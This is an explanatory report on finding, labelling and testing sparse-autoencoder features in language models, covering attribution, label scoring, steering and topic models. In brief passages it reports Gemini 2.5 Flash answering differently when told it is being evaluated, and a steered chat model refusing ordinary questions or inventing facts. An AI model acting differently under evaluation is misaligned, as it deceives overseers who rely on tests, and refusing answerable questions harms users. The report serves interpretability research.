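The best features were in the middle layers. In the smaller model, the top feature for known names fires on "Michael Jordan", and the top feature for unknown names fires on "Michael Joordan". The same two features also separate the film *12 Angry Men* from "20 Angry Men", and "Yellow Submarine" from "Turquoise Submarine". On 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, the unknown-name features fired more often and the known-name features less often, as the researchers had predicted.

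The features also affected the model's behavior. When Ferrando and colleagues turned up the unknown-name feature in the chat version of the smaller model, it refused to answer almost every question about unknown names and also declined to say where LeBron James was born. Removing that feature's direction from the model's weights made refusals much rarer. Turning up the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly overall, but in one case the model gave a birth date for Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

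The names a model can recall facts about also appear often in its training data, so the ranking alone can't show whether these features track what the model can recall or just how familiar a name is. But the steering results suggest that these features affect whether the model answers or refuses, which makes them relevant to invented facts either way.

### Ranking by effect on the output

Contrast sets rank features by when they fire, but a feature can fire strongly without having much effect on the output. To explain a particular output, a researcher needs to find the features that helped produce it.

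The direct way to measure a feature's effect is ablation, which means setting the feature to zero and running the model again. This takes a separate run for every feature that fires at every token, so Templeton and colleagues often used a faster estimate called attribution to decide which features to ablate. A language model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, and then turns these scores into probabilities. The researcher picks the token to explain and a baseline token to compare it with. Let *m* be the logit of the first minus the logit of the second. The attribution of feature *i* at one position in the text is:

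attributionᵢ = zᵢ × (dᵢ · ∇m)

Here zᵢ is the feature's value and dᵢ is its direction. The gradient ∇m gives the rate at which *m* rises as each dimension of the activation increases, and its dot product with dᵢ is the rate at which *m* rises along the feature's direction. Multiplying this rate by zᵢ gives the feature's attribution, an estimate of how far *m* would fall without the feature. A feature with a value of 10 and a rate of 0.02 has an attribution of 0.2. Another with a value of 4 and a rate of 0.5 has an attribution of 2, ten times as much, even though it fires less than half as strongly.

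Templeton and colleagues used attribution and ablation to study why the model continued the prompt 'John says, "I want to be alone right now." John feels' with "sad" rather than "happy". Both methods picked out the same top two features. One was for a need or desire to be alone, and it fired from the word "alone" onwards. The other was for sadness, and it fired on "John feels", although the prompt never mentions sadness. When they ranked features by average activation instead, leaving aside those that fire on the start of any text, the need to be alone still came first, but the next two features were for "be" in phrases like "want to be" and for the word "alone". The most active features mostly represented the words in the prompt, so someone who looked only at those would have missed the inference about how John felt.

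The gap was wider when the model had to name the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, which takes several steps. The features with the largest effects on the answer, "Sacramento", were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. The Lakers feature ranked 70th by activation and the California feature 97th. Of the ten features with the largest ablation effects, eight were among the top ten by attribution and only three among the top ten by activation. When the researchers asked for the biggest rival of Bryant's team instead, the California and Los Angeles features had little effect, which is what we would expect if attribution picks out steps towards a specific answer.

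Templeton and colleagues admit that this example is somewhat cherry-picked. With a different baseline token, the list sometimes consisted mostly of features for trivia questions or places in general, which may only have led the model to answer with a city. For some other prompts, the list contained only features for the input or the output and no intermediate steps, perhaps because those steps happen at other layers. Attribution also explains one output at a time, so it can't show which concepts the model represents but didn't use for that output. It is most useful for investigating a specific worrying output. Templeton and colleagues used it to study refusals of harmful requests, and *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) applied it to misaligned answers.

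### Neighbours and maps

A researcher who has found one good feature can look for others by listing the features with the highest cosine similarity to it, because features for related concepts tend to have similar directions. Cosine similarity is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are perpendicular.

Templeton and colleagues found that the features close to the Golden Gate Bridge feature included ones for Alcatraz and the Presidio, both in San Francisco. Features for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite were further away, and features for tourist regions elsewhere, such as the Isle of Skye, were further still. A feature for immunology had groups of features around it for weakened immune systems, particular diseases and vaccines, and a separate group for immunity in the legal and social sense. A feature for inner conflict was surrounded by features for trade-offs, opposing principles and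 guilt.

Searching a feature's neighbours is a good way to collect the pieces of a split feature, and it can turn up concepts the researcher wouldn't have thought to write a prompt for. But it only finds features near one that someone has already found.

A map of the whole dictionary doesn't need a starting point. Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026), in *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, built one called Concept Explorer. They wanted users to be able to find the main concepts in a dictionary, the rarest ones, and the relationships between them. They tried it on 36,864 features from SmolLM2, a small open language model:

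1. They ran 1.7 million sentences through the model and saved the 16 passages on which each feature fired most strongly.
2. A language model wrote a short label for each feature from these passages.
3. Another model turned each label into a vector, so that labels with similar meanings had similar vectors.
4. An algorithm called HUMAP arranged the vectors on a flat map with several levels. The top level shows only some of the features, as landmarks. Each landmark stands for a region of similar features, and selecting it opens that region at the level below.

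A large region on the map suggests a common kind of concept, while a small region or an isolated point may be a rare feature. For example, exploring a cluster of punctuation features led to one specifically for dashes and list markers. Expanding one landmark for symbols showed 20 features in separate groups for programming, placeholders and lists.

Concept Explorer arranges features by their labels, whereas Templeton and colleagues compared directions. Two features with similar labels will be neighbours on the map even if the model uses them in unrelated ways, and a feature with a bad label will be in the wrong place. This seems to have happened, because the prompt for writing labels marked the important token in each passage with double angle brackets, and some labels describe those brackets as if they were part of the original text. One label describes its feature as capturing interface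 tokens "highlighted with double-angle-bracket markup". The same mistake may partly explain the map's group of placeholder features. Marcílio-Jr and Eler don't test whether people find more with the map than without it, so for now it is only a promising way to browse.

### Comparing collections of texts

Features can also describe texts that the model didn't write. Researchers run the model on the texts and use its thousands of features as tags. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used Llama 3.3 70B, with a dictionary of 65,536 features, to find differences between chatbots' answers.

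Jiang and colleagues gave the same 1,000 prompts to several chatbots and recorded which features fired anywhere in each answer. For each feature, they took the share of one chatbot's answers in which the feature fired and subtracted the highest share for any other chatbot. A language model then wrote new labels for the 200 features with the largest differences and summarised them in at most ten hypotheses. A language model judge checked every answer against each hypothesis. The reported differences come from the judge's counts, so a badly labelled feature could lead to a useless hypothesis but couldn't create a false difference by itself.

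Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, clarified ambiguities 20 percentage points more often than nine other leading models and invited further interaction 46 points more often. For example, when a riddle about eggs in a carton ended by asking how many eggs had left the basket, Grok 4 pointed out that there was no basket and gave a separate answer for each thing the user might have meant. *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders*, an earlier forum post on the project by Nick and Lily, also describes GPT-OSS-120B's frequent use of tables and notes that Gemini 2.5 Pro often opens with phrases like "Of course!".

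In a comparison more relevant to safety, Jiang and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash coding tasks with and without a note that it was being evaluated. With the note, its answers showed structured thinking 19 percentage points more often and gave formal definitions in an academic tone 18 percentage points more often.

For comparison, Jiang and colleagues had a language model read pairs of answers directly and summarise the differences. This cost two to eight times as much as using feature activations, and the differences it found were smaller on average. Much of the saving comes from processing each chatbot's answers once and reusing the activations in every comparison. They mostly used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the language model in these tests because it was cheap, so a stronger model might narrow the gap in quality.

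Labels are the least reliable part of this step too. When Nick and Lily compared ordinary answers with versions rewritten to sound organised, the third feature on the list was labelled as covering Qt (a programming framework) and other technology terms beginning with Q. It was probably responding to the letter Q in front of each question, since the first two features were about question-and-answer formats.

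Jiang and colleagues also searched for correlations they had not specified in advance. They examined 10,000 examples from the training data of Tulu 3, an open model made by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B, for pairs of features, one in the prompt and one in the response, that occurred together much more often than chance would predict. Features for mathematics, lists and mathematical typesetting in prompts often occurred with features for hope in responses. When they read the examples, they found that many answers to maths problems contained the phrase "I hope it is correct". A language model given the same data and asked for unexpected correlations had missed this.

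They then tested Tulu 3 on new prompts and found that it had picked up the habit, especially on problems with several parts and a character. The habit also carried over to some coding questions. The standard chat version of Llama 3.1 8B never used the phrase. That wording came from a formatting instruction given to the model that wrote the training data. The quirk is harmless, but a worse habit could enter a model the same way, and this search found the habit without anyone having to guess what it might be.

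### Finding features that predict an outcome

Sometimes each text comes with an outcome, such as how many people clicked on a headline. *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) introduced HypotheSAEs, a three-step method for finding the concepts that predict the outcome.

1. An embedding model turns each text into one vector, and a small autoencoder with about a thousand features learns to rebuild these vectors. It doesn't see the outcomes.
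2. A regression predicts the outcome from the features. Its L1 penalty pushes most of the weights to exactly zero, and the researcher raises the penalty until only the desired number of features, such as 20, is left.
3. A language model reads ten texts on which a feature fires strongly and ten on which it fires weakly, and proposes a concept that separates them. It does this three times, and the method keeps the proposal that best matches the feature on 200 more texts.

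Each label then becomes a hypothesis, such as "headlines that mention surprise get more clicks". To test the hypothesis, a language model marks which texts in a new set contain the concept, without using the feature.

Choosing features first and labelling them afterwards could easily go wrong, because the feature that predicts clicks and the concept in its label are different things. Movva and colleagues proved a limit on how much this can matter. Let Z be 1 when the feature fires on a text and 0 otherwise, let Ẑ be 1 when the text contains the labelled concept and 0 otherwise, and let the outcome Y lie between 0 and 1. The separation score S(Z) is the difference between the average outcome when Z is 1 and when Z is 0, ignoring the sign, and S(Ẑ) is the same for the concept. The mismatch between feature and label is:

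δ = (1 − min(specificity, sensitivity)) / min(Pr[Z = 0], Pr[Ẑ = 0])

Specificity is how often the concept is present when the feature fires, and sensitivity is how often the feature fires when the concept is present. The result is:

|S(Ẑ) − S(Z)| ≤ δ

Movva and colleagues call this a triangle inequality. If the feature is close to the outcome and the label is close to the feature, then the label can't be far from the outcome. Suppose a feature separates the outcomes by 0.30, its label has a specificity of 0.90 and a sensitivity of 0.95, and both the feature and the concept are absent from 95 percent of texts. Then δ is 0.10 / 0.95, about 0.11, and the labelled concept must separate the outcomes by at least 0.19.

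The guarantee disappears quickly as labels get worse. For a feature with a separation of 0.15, the inequality guarantees nothing unless the label's specificity and sensitivity are above about 0.86. In the headline data, all but one of the confirmed hypotheses had a separation between 0.09 and 0.16. So the inequality explains why the procedure can work and why good labels matter, but the evidence for any particular hypothesis must come from the test on fresh texts.

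Movva and colleagues first tried the method on data with known answers. They took Wikipedia articles and bills from the US Congress, which people had already sorted into topics, and set the outcome to 1 for texts in any of the most common topics. A perfect method would recover those topics. They then used three real datasets to predict clicks on headlines, ratings in restaurant reviews and the party of speakers in Congress. Each method proposed 20 hypotheses per dataset. For the known topics, the table shows F1 scores, which combine specificity and sensitivity and have a maximum of 1. For the real datasets, it shows the number of hypotheses that were statistically significant on new texts.

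| Method | Wikipedia, 5 topics | Wikipedia, 15 topics | Bills, 5 topics | Significant hypotheses (of 60) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 45 |
| BERTopic | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 23 |
| NLParam | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 24 |
| HypoGeniC | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 20 |

BERTopic groups similar texts into topics, NLParam labels the units of a network trained to predict the outcome, and HypoGeniC shows examples to a language model and asks it for hypotheses. HypotheSAEs found two of the five Wikipedia topics exactly. Its versions of the other three were slightly too narrow or too broad, such as highways in New York instead of roads in the Northeast.

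On the real data, headlines that mentioned surprise or shock got more clicks, and those containing a question to the reader got fewer. Previous researchers had studied some of these datasets closely, so Movva and colleagues checked whether their hypotheses added anything to the earlier findings. Of 100 hypotheses about the speeches, 33 were significant, and 28 remained so after they controlled for 300 phrases that an earlier study had linked to one party or the other. The hypotheses were also easier to interpret than the phrases. The earlier study had found that Democrats said "oil companies" more often, while one hypothesis from HypotheSAEs was that they *criticised* oil companies.

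HypotheSAEs took 18 minutes to run on the speeches and cost $1.29, compared with about ten hours and $11 for HypoGeniC and fifteen hours and $70 for NLParam. All three methods used GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, or both, so the scores and prices are out of date. Current language models would probably make the competing methods better and cheaper, but they would also write better labels for HypotheSAEs. HypotheSAEs still has the advantage that its costs hardly grow with the number of texts, because the language model only processes the features that the regression selects.

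The method's hypotheses describe correlations, so a feature can predict clicks without causing them. The method also reports only concepts that help predict the outcome, so it leaves out any concept that appears equally in every text.

### Testing a search on concepts already known

A search for unknown concepts is hard to judge because there is no list of right answers. In a rediscovery test, researchers use data in which people have already identified some concepts, hide these concepts from the search, and check how many it finds. The Wikipedia and bills experiments were rediscovery tests. Jiang and colleagues ran another by hiding ten texts with odd combinations, such as Croatian with many emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. Their search for pairs of features recovered the combinations. A language model that read the whole collection found them only some of the time, and its success depended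 on the order of the texts.

Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025) ran the most thorough tests, using a model that processes images, in *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained autoencoders on the model's activations for ordinary photographs, without labels, then tested them on a second set of photographs in which people had outlined and named the objects. For each kind of object, they looked for the single feature that best picked out the right parts of the pictures. They counted that kind of object as found if the feature's average precision was at least 0.3 out of a maximum of 1, which is a fairly low threshold. Older methods for breaking data into components found at most 8 percent of the kinds of object. A standard autoencoder found 26 percent, and the best type of autoencoder they tried found 58 percent.

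In photographs of fish, the same approach found seven out of ten body parts. It did worse on parts that take up little of the image, so this kind of search is more likely to miss rare concepts than common ones.

These two tests used the labels to pick the best feature for each concept, so they show that the dictionary contained the features, but someone without labels might never have found them. Beattie and colleagues' third test also tested the search for features. Some butterflies of the species *Heliconius erato* and *Heliconius melpomene* look almost identical, and biologists have spent decades working out how to tell them apart. For three such pairs, the researchers ranked features by how well they separated the two species, scoring each feature by twice the distance between its AUC and 0.5. They used no information about wings. A butterfly expert on the team then looked at the top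 five features for each pair. Between three and five of them, always including the first, matched traits that biologists already use, such as the fringe of the hindwing.

The expert knew what the team hoped to find, which may have made some matches easier to see. Concepts that people have already named are also likely to be easier to find and recognise than ones nobody has noticed. Beattie and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet discovered any new biology. Their ranking did reveal a labelling error they weren't looking for. The picture labelled *melpomene* that ranked highest on the feature for the shape of the hindwing rays was an *erato*.

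## Naming a feature and testing the name

A researcher can read the passages and label a shortlist of twenty features by hand. But language models write most published labels, so anyone who searches a dictionary by label depends on how well the models described the features.

### How a language model writes a label

The usual procedure grew out of work at OpenAI in 2023 on labelling neurons. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open-source version with these steps:

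1. They run the model on ten million tokens of web text and record where each feature fires.
2. For each feature, they pick 40 passages of 32 tokens on which it fires. They put double angle brackets around the firing tokens and list the strength of each one after the passage.
3. They ask another language model, Llama 3.1 70B, for a short description of what the marked tokens have in common. The prompt tells it not to mention the brackets and not to list several possible answers.

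In 2024, this cost about $200 per million features. Replacing Llama with Claude 3.5 Sonnet barely improved the labels, and human-written labels were about as good. Features that depend on more than 32 tokens of context probably get poor labels. Paulo and colleagues left that problem for later.

The passages used to write a label can make it too narrow or too broad. One feature fires most strongly on the word "buffer". The language model was given only the feature's top-activating examples, and it described a buffer that separates or protects one thing from another. But the feature also fires on "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy", and a label written from passages across its full range of activation strengths covered those too. Predictions of where the feature fires on new text were 74 percent accurate with the narrow label and 93 percent accurate with the wider one.

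For another feature, the top-activating examples produced the better label. It described food and events with food, and was 89 percent accurate. Passages from the whole activation range led the language model to write a label about words near prepositions and articles, which was 54 percent accurate, when guessing would get 50. Sampling the whole range works better on average, but it is safer to write a label each way and keep the one that is more accurate on new text.

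### Scoring the label on new text

To score a label, researchers give it to a language model along with passages that were not used to write it. In simulation, the test that Cunningham and colleagues used, the model predicts how strongly the feature fires on each token. Paulo and colleagues added two tests that cost less than a fifth as much. In detection, the model reads whole passages and decides which ones make the feature fire. In fuzzing, the model reads passages with some tokens marked and decides whether the marked tokens fit the label.

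Paulo and colleagues tested each label on 100 passages where the feature fires, ten from each tenth of its activation range, and 100 where it doesn't. The median label scored 0.74 in detection and 0.76 in fuzzing, compared with 0.51 for random labels. Running more than one test is useful because different tests catch different faults. A label about web addresses with query parameters scored 0.97 in fuzzing but 0.19 in simulation, since it didn't specify which part of the address mattered. Another label, about verbs that link a subject to more information, scored 0.90 in fuzzing but 0.43 in detection, because it described the right kind of word but was too vague about the sentences in which the feature fires.

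Scores also depend on how hard the test passages are. Cunningham and colleagues found that their scores dropped significantly when they tested labels only on random fragments and left out the top-activating ones, although their features still beat the baselines. Passages where the feature doesn't fire are often too easy. Most features fire on less than 0.1 percent of text, so a random passage will seldom contain the word in the label. The test then can't distinguish a feature for the word from a feature for the word in one particular context.

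Newer methods test labels on near misses. In *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes some prompts that fit the label and others that fall just outside it. The label's score is the harmonic mean of the share of fitting prompts on which the feature fires and the share of near misses on which it does not. An AI agent then revises the label and repeats the test, for up to ten rounds. On 100 features from Gemma Scope, this method scored 91.4 percent, compared with 78.3 percent for an earlier agent. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) also improved on labels written in one attempt, by having an agent propose rival labels and test them with targeted prompts.

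A high score may not depend on the label. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia for 500 features of GPT-2 small. When the feature fires on a passage, the software marks only the tokens with at least 30 percent of the peak strength. When the feature doesn't fire, the software marks as many tokens as the feature fires on, at any strength, in an average firing passage. As a result, firing passages had 1.9 marks on average and non-firing passages had 3.6. A rule that only counts marks, given the number in non-firing passages, was 96.9 percent accurate, while the language models that read the labels were 83.8 percent accurate. A similar rule that wasn't given that number was still 90 percent accurate on new GPT-2 features, though the result for a small sample of Gemma features was unclear.

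Chen found no sign that the language models were using this shortcut, and the labels were informative. In a simulation test without these clues, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the feature's activations when the scorer was given the right label, and 0.01 when it was given another feature's label. But a fuzzing score of 0.84 means little without knowing how a rule that ignores the label would score on the same passages.

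### Specificity and sensitivity

A label can fail because the feature often fires when the labelled concept is absent (low specificity) or often doesn't fire when the concept is present (low sensitivity).

Paulo and colleagues use "sensitivity" for the share of firings that a label covers, which is called "specificity" in this report, so it helps to check each paper's definition.

Suppose a feature fires on 200 of 10,000 passages, most of them about lemons. Three people propose labels for it. The last column gives the score each label would get in a detection test if the scorer made no mistakes.

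| Label | Passages with the concept | Of these, feature fires on | Specificity | Sensitivity | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citrus fruit | 950 | 190 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.94 |
| Lemons | 210 | 186 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| Lemon juice in recipes | 62 | 60 | 0.30 | 0.97 | 0.65 |

The name "citrus fruit" fits 190 of the 200 passages on which the feature fires (95%), but the feature fires on only 190 of the 950 passages about citrus fruit (20%). With the name "lemon juice in recipes", the feature fires on most of the passages that fit, but many of the passages on which it fires are about something else.

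The detection test hardly penalises the citrus label. The feature does not fire on 9,800 passages, and only 760 of those mention citrus fruit, so the scorer classifies 92 percent of them correctly, along with 95 percent of the passages where the feature does fire. Random text rarely contains the concept, so detection mostly measures specificity.

Measuring a feature's sensitivity requires many texts that contain the concept. If the feature doesn't fire on them, the feature may be insensitive or its label may be wrong. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, avoided this ambiguity by generating test texts without using the label. They showed a language model 15 passages on which a feature fires, asked it to write ten similar ones, and counted how many of the new passages made the feature fire. In a Gemma Scope dictionary of a million features, 1,347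 of the features they tested had a label score of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 fired on at most half of the new passages, and 23 on at most a fifth.

In a blind comparison, people rated 79 percent of the new texts that failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples. They gave the same rating to only 83 percent of actual examples, so the failures were not due to poorly matched texts. One known cause is feature absorption, in which a general feature, such as one for mathematics, doesn't activate because a more specific one, such as algebra, activates instead. Larger dictionaries had lower average sensitivity. Tian and colleagues excluded about four-fifths of the features in the million-feature dictionary because they were too rare or didn't activate on shortened versions of their own examples, so these figures may not hold for the excluded features.

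### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

The best-known label of all belongs to a feature in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary. Templeton and colleagues took about a thousand of its activations and had Claude 3 Opus rate how well "the Golden Gate Bridge" described each one:

| Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | The label is irrelevant to the whole passage |
| 1 | It is related to the passage, but only vaguely or not near the firing token |
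| 2 | It is loosely related to the firing token, or related to the text nearby |
| 3 | It cleanly identifies the text that made the feature fire |

The strong activations all fit the label well, and nearly all of the strongest were on references to the bridge. As the activations got weaker, more of the passages were about other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and other monuments.

These ratings measure specificity. Templeton and colleagues had more trouble measuring sensitivity and made only a basic check. They took the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, including Chinese, Russian and Greek, and deleted any English in brackets. In every language, this feature had the highest average activation of any in the dictionary, so it doesn't depend on the English name. But the test used only a few sentences that define the bridge, so it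 doesn't show how often the feature misses a passing mention. They also tested the label by steering, which means setting a feature to a chosen value while the model runs. When they set this feature to ten times its maximum activation, Claude began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge.

A forum post, *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity*, objected that strong activations are rare. Claude gave a typical passage where the feature fires a rating of 0, meaning that the text has nothing to do with the bridge. Judging by eye from the published graph, the post estimated that the label fits less than 10 percent of activations, and compared the label to naming water "the drowning liquid". Weak activations would matter if someone used a feature for code errors as an alarm that shuts an AI system down, because harmless text would keep setting it off. A higher threshold would stop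 the false alarms but miss some real errors.

Templeton and colleagues had already reported that specificity falls at low strengths, but they were not very concerned, partly because the largest activations have the most influence on the model's behaviour. They also found that rounding small activations down to zero can improve specificity without making the reconstruction much worse, which suggests that many small activations are noise. Others may be meaningful, because their strength could represent the model's confidence or how central an example is. The label may also be slightly wrong in a way that only shows at low strengths.

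A commenter on the post proposed weighting each activation by its strength when calculating specificity. Suppose 10 percent of a feature's activations are about the bridge, with a strength of 50, and the other 90 percent are unrelated, with a strength of 2. Specificity is 0.10 if every activation counts equally, but (10 × 50) / (10 × 50 + 90 × 2) = 0.74 if they are weighted by strength. The commenter also warned that weak activations still affect the model's predictions somewhat, so they can't all be noise.

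Both sides seem right about different uses. "The Golden Gate Bridge" is a good description of what a high value means but a bad one of what any nonzero value means. Anyone who uses the feature to find or count mentions of the bridge should set a threshold and report specificity and sensitivity above it.

### The code-error feature

A feature from the smallest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary is a better example of how to test a label. Templeton and colleagues noticed that it fired on a Python function that misspelled "right" as "rihgt". Many labels would fit that one case, so they designed further tests to distinguish between the labels.

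| Test | Result | Label or explanation it counts against |
|---|---|---|
| The same typo in C and Scheme | Fires | Errors in Python |
| The same typo in English directions ("turn rihgt") | Silent | Typos in general |
| Dividing by zero, or giving a function invalid input | Fires | Typos in code |
| Correct code, feature set to 3 times its maximum | Claude invents an error message | The feature has no effect on the output |
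| Code with the typo, feature set to −5 times its maximum | Claude gives the result that correct code would have given | The feature only adds error messages |

The test in which the feature did not fire is as valuable as the others, because passages on which a feature fires can never rule out a broader label. The researchers also read other passages on which the feature fired and found code that added strings to numbers, false assertions such as 1 == 2, and programs that ended with an error code.

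The first three results show only that the feature responds to errors. Steering tested whether it also affects what Claude writes. Turning the feature up made Claude report an error that wasn't there, and turning it down made Claude carry on as if the typo didn't exist. When the prompt ended with a marker for a new line of code, Claude rewrote the function without the typo, although this depended on the exact wording of the prompt.

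Templeton and colleagues suspect that many other features represent particular kinds of code error, so this one may have low sensitivity. According to the forum post, it also fires on many things that aren't errors. It would have been useful to test the feature on correct code that looks suspicious.

The researchers tested another feature, for functions that add numbers, on even more similar examples. It fired on a function's name when the function returned x + y but not when it returned x * y. It also fired on a function that did not add numbers itself but called one that did. When the researchers increased the feature's activation while Claude read a function that multiplies 1 by 2, Claude answered 3 and explained that the function returns the sum.

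### Firing on a concept and affecting the output

A feature's encoder row and decoder direction are separate weights, so a label can accurately describe when the feature fires but misdescribe its effect on the output.

In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024) found features that had accurate labels but no visible effect on the model's output. They trained very small language models on artificial languages whose rules they knew completely. One feature fired only on adjectives, but setting it anywhere between its maximum and the negative of its maximum hardly changed the share of adjectives in the output or how often the sentences were grammatical. In a model of arithmetic expressions, another feature fired exactly when one more expression was needed to finish, but changing its value didn't affect how many expressions the model wrote.

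In larger models, many features affect the output in ways their usual labels don't mention. Liu and colleagues give the example of a feature that fires on words about cats and makes words like "cute" and "lovely" more likely. Because "cats" or "affectionate words" alone would describe only half of this feature, they write one label for the input, another for the output, and a third for the connection between them. Among the features with reliable labels for both input and output, 70.7 percent had an output meaning that differed from the input meaning. Language models made most of these judgements. A second language model agreed with the first on 87 percent of decisions about whether an output label passed, and on 80 percent of those about the connection.

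Researchers can also describe features without any text. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, compare a feature's encoder weights with the model's vector for each token in its vocabulary to find the tokens that tend to make the feature fire. They compare the feature's decoder direction with the weights that produce the logits to find the tokens it promotes. For example, one feature in Gemma-2-9B promotes "freezer", "ice", "frozen" and similar words.

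On average across layers, about a quarter of the features in two Gemma 2 models promoted a coherent group of tokens. That share depends on thresholds the researchers chose, so their causal test is more informative. They set each of these features to zero on the passages that activated it most, then compared the effect with removing another feature of similar size at the same token. Removing the feature with the coherent group had a larger effect on its top token in 88 to 100 percent of pairs.

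Liu and Deng also found features that mainly affect attention, the process that determines which earlier tokens a model draws information from. Removing these features changed the next layer's attention far more than removing comparable ones did. Such a feature could have a specific function in the model even if no description fits the tokens it activates on, so a bad label score doesn't show that a feature is useless.

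A feature's effect can also change with the text. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed the same feature in many contexts and compared how the logits changed. They rarely found one consistent effect. Features for facts, such as which country a city is in, had more regular effects than features for operations, such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt. This makes sense because a feature that helps with copying should promote whichever word the model has to copy.

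One striking steering result doesn't establish what a feature does in general, partly because steering often uses values that never occur naturally. For example, it can set the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its natural maximum, or give features in the same dictionary negative values, which they never take on their own. Steering shows what a feature's direction can make the model do, but ablating the feature on ordinary text is a better test of what it contributes there.

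### Labels for models that have learned nothing

A high label score may not show what a model has learned, because features from a model with random weights can score similarly. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, studied the Pythia models, open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the weights with random numbers of the same average and spread, trained sparse autoencoders on the activations, and labelled 100 features from each. For the largest model, the fuzzing scores overlapped with those from the trained version. Scores fell to near chance only in a control that gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred. Training made more difference in smaller models.

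One possible explanation is that a random network still turns the same word into similar activations each time, so an autoencoder can learn a feature for that word. The label "the word 'because'" would be accurate and easy to score, even though the network has learned nothing.

Heap and colleagues checked this by measuring how a feature's activation is spread over different tokens in its top-activating examples:

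H = −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ

Here pₜ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token *t*. The entropy, H, is 0 bits if the feature fires on a single token and 2 bits if it is spread equally over four. In trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as we would expect if later features are more abstract. In random models it tended to be lower and didn't rise in this way. High entropy alone isn't evidence of abstraction, because random models also had high-entropy features, which fired on unrelated tokens. The features most likely to reflect learning have both high entropy and a good label score.

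In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised part of the autoencoder and left the trained model unchanged. In one version, each feature's direction had to stay close to its random starting point, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. The labels for these features had an average detection accuracy of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for a normal autoencoder.

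That result is less damaging than it sounds. A direction can meet this condition and still have a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a direction learned in training, while two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Training could also change the encoder, which determines when features fire. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the encoder at random values instead, only about 30 percent of features scored above 0.7. When Paulo and colleagues labelled the features of an autoencoder with no training at all, the median scores were 0.54 and 0.55, close to chance.

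A high score shows that the label describes much of the text on which a feature fires, but not that the model learned the concept, because a feature for a single word can score just as well in a network with random weights. The tests on the code-error feature are much stronger evidence of learning. It is hard to see how such a network could produce a feature that fires on a typo in Scheme and on a division by zero in Python, but not on the same typo in an English sentence.

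## Finding the topics that run through a body of text

Someone with fifty thousand restaurant reviews usually wants to know which subjects the collection covers, how much of each it contains, and how the balance changes over time. Labels for single features don't provide this overview, because many features respond to something local, such as a word or a typo. Statisticians have long used topic models to get one, and several groups have combined these models with sparse autoencoders.

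### What a topic model does

The classic topic model is latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), from 2003. In LDA, a topic is a list of probabilities, one for every word in the vocabulary. A sport topic might give "team" a probability of 0.02 and "mortgage" almost none. Each document is a mixture of topics, so an article about a football club's debts might be 70 percent sport and 30 percent finance. LDA assumes that each document came about as follows:

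1. Draw the document's mixture, θ, from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces sets of proportions that add up to 1.
2. Draw the number of words.
3. For each word, pick a topic at random in proportion to θ, then pick a word at random using that topic's probabilities.

People don't write this way, but a computer can work backwards from real documents to the topics and mixtures that best account for their words. A word's probability in a document is the average of its probabilities in the topics, weighted by θ. If "debt" has a probability of 0.001 in the sport topic and 0.02 in the finance topic, its probability in the football article is 0.7 × 0.001 + 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.0067, or about seven words in a thousand.

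A topic doesn't depend on any one word. An article can be mostly about sport without containing the word "sport". The word "match" in a leaflet on fire safety adds little to the sport topic, because the words around it belong to other topics. A feature for the word "match", however, would fire both in the leaflet and in a sport article that used the word.

LDA only counts words, so it can miss that two documents describe the same event in different vocabulary. It also leaves the reader to work out what the probable words in each topic have in common. Sparse autoencoders might help with both problems.

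### The argument that an autoencoder is a topic model

Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*, argue that a sparse autoencoder already is a topic model, with directions in place of word lists. They start from embeddings of whole documents or images and assume that each one came about in much the same way as a document in LDA:

1. Draw the mixture θ, as before.
2. Draw the number of contributions, which replace the words.
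3. For each contribution, pick a topic in proportion to θ. Draw a direction near that topic's average direction and a positive strength, and multiply them.
4. Add up all the contributions, plus some random noise.

Three assumptions turn this into the loss of an autoencoder:

- There are very many contributions, and each is very small, so that their total stays finite.
- Contributions from the same topic all point in exactly the same direction.
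- Once the mixture is fixed, the total strength of one topic is independent of the total strength of any other.

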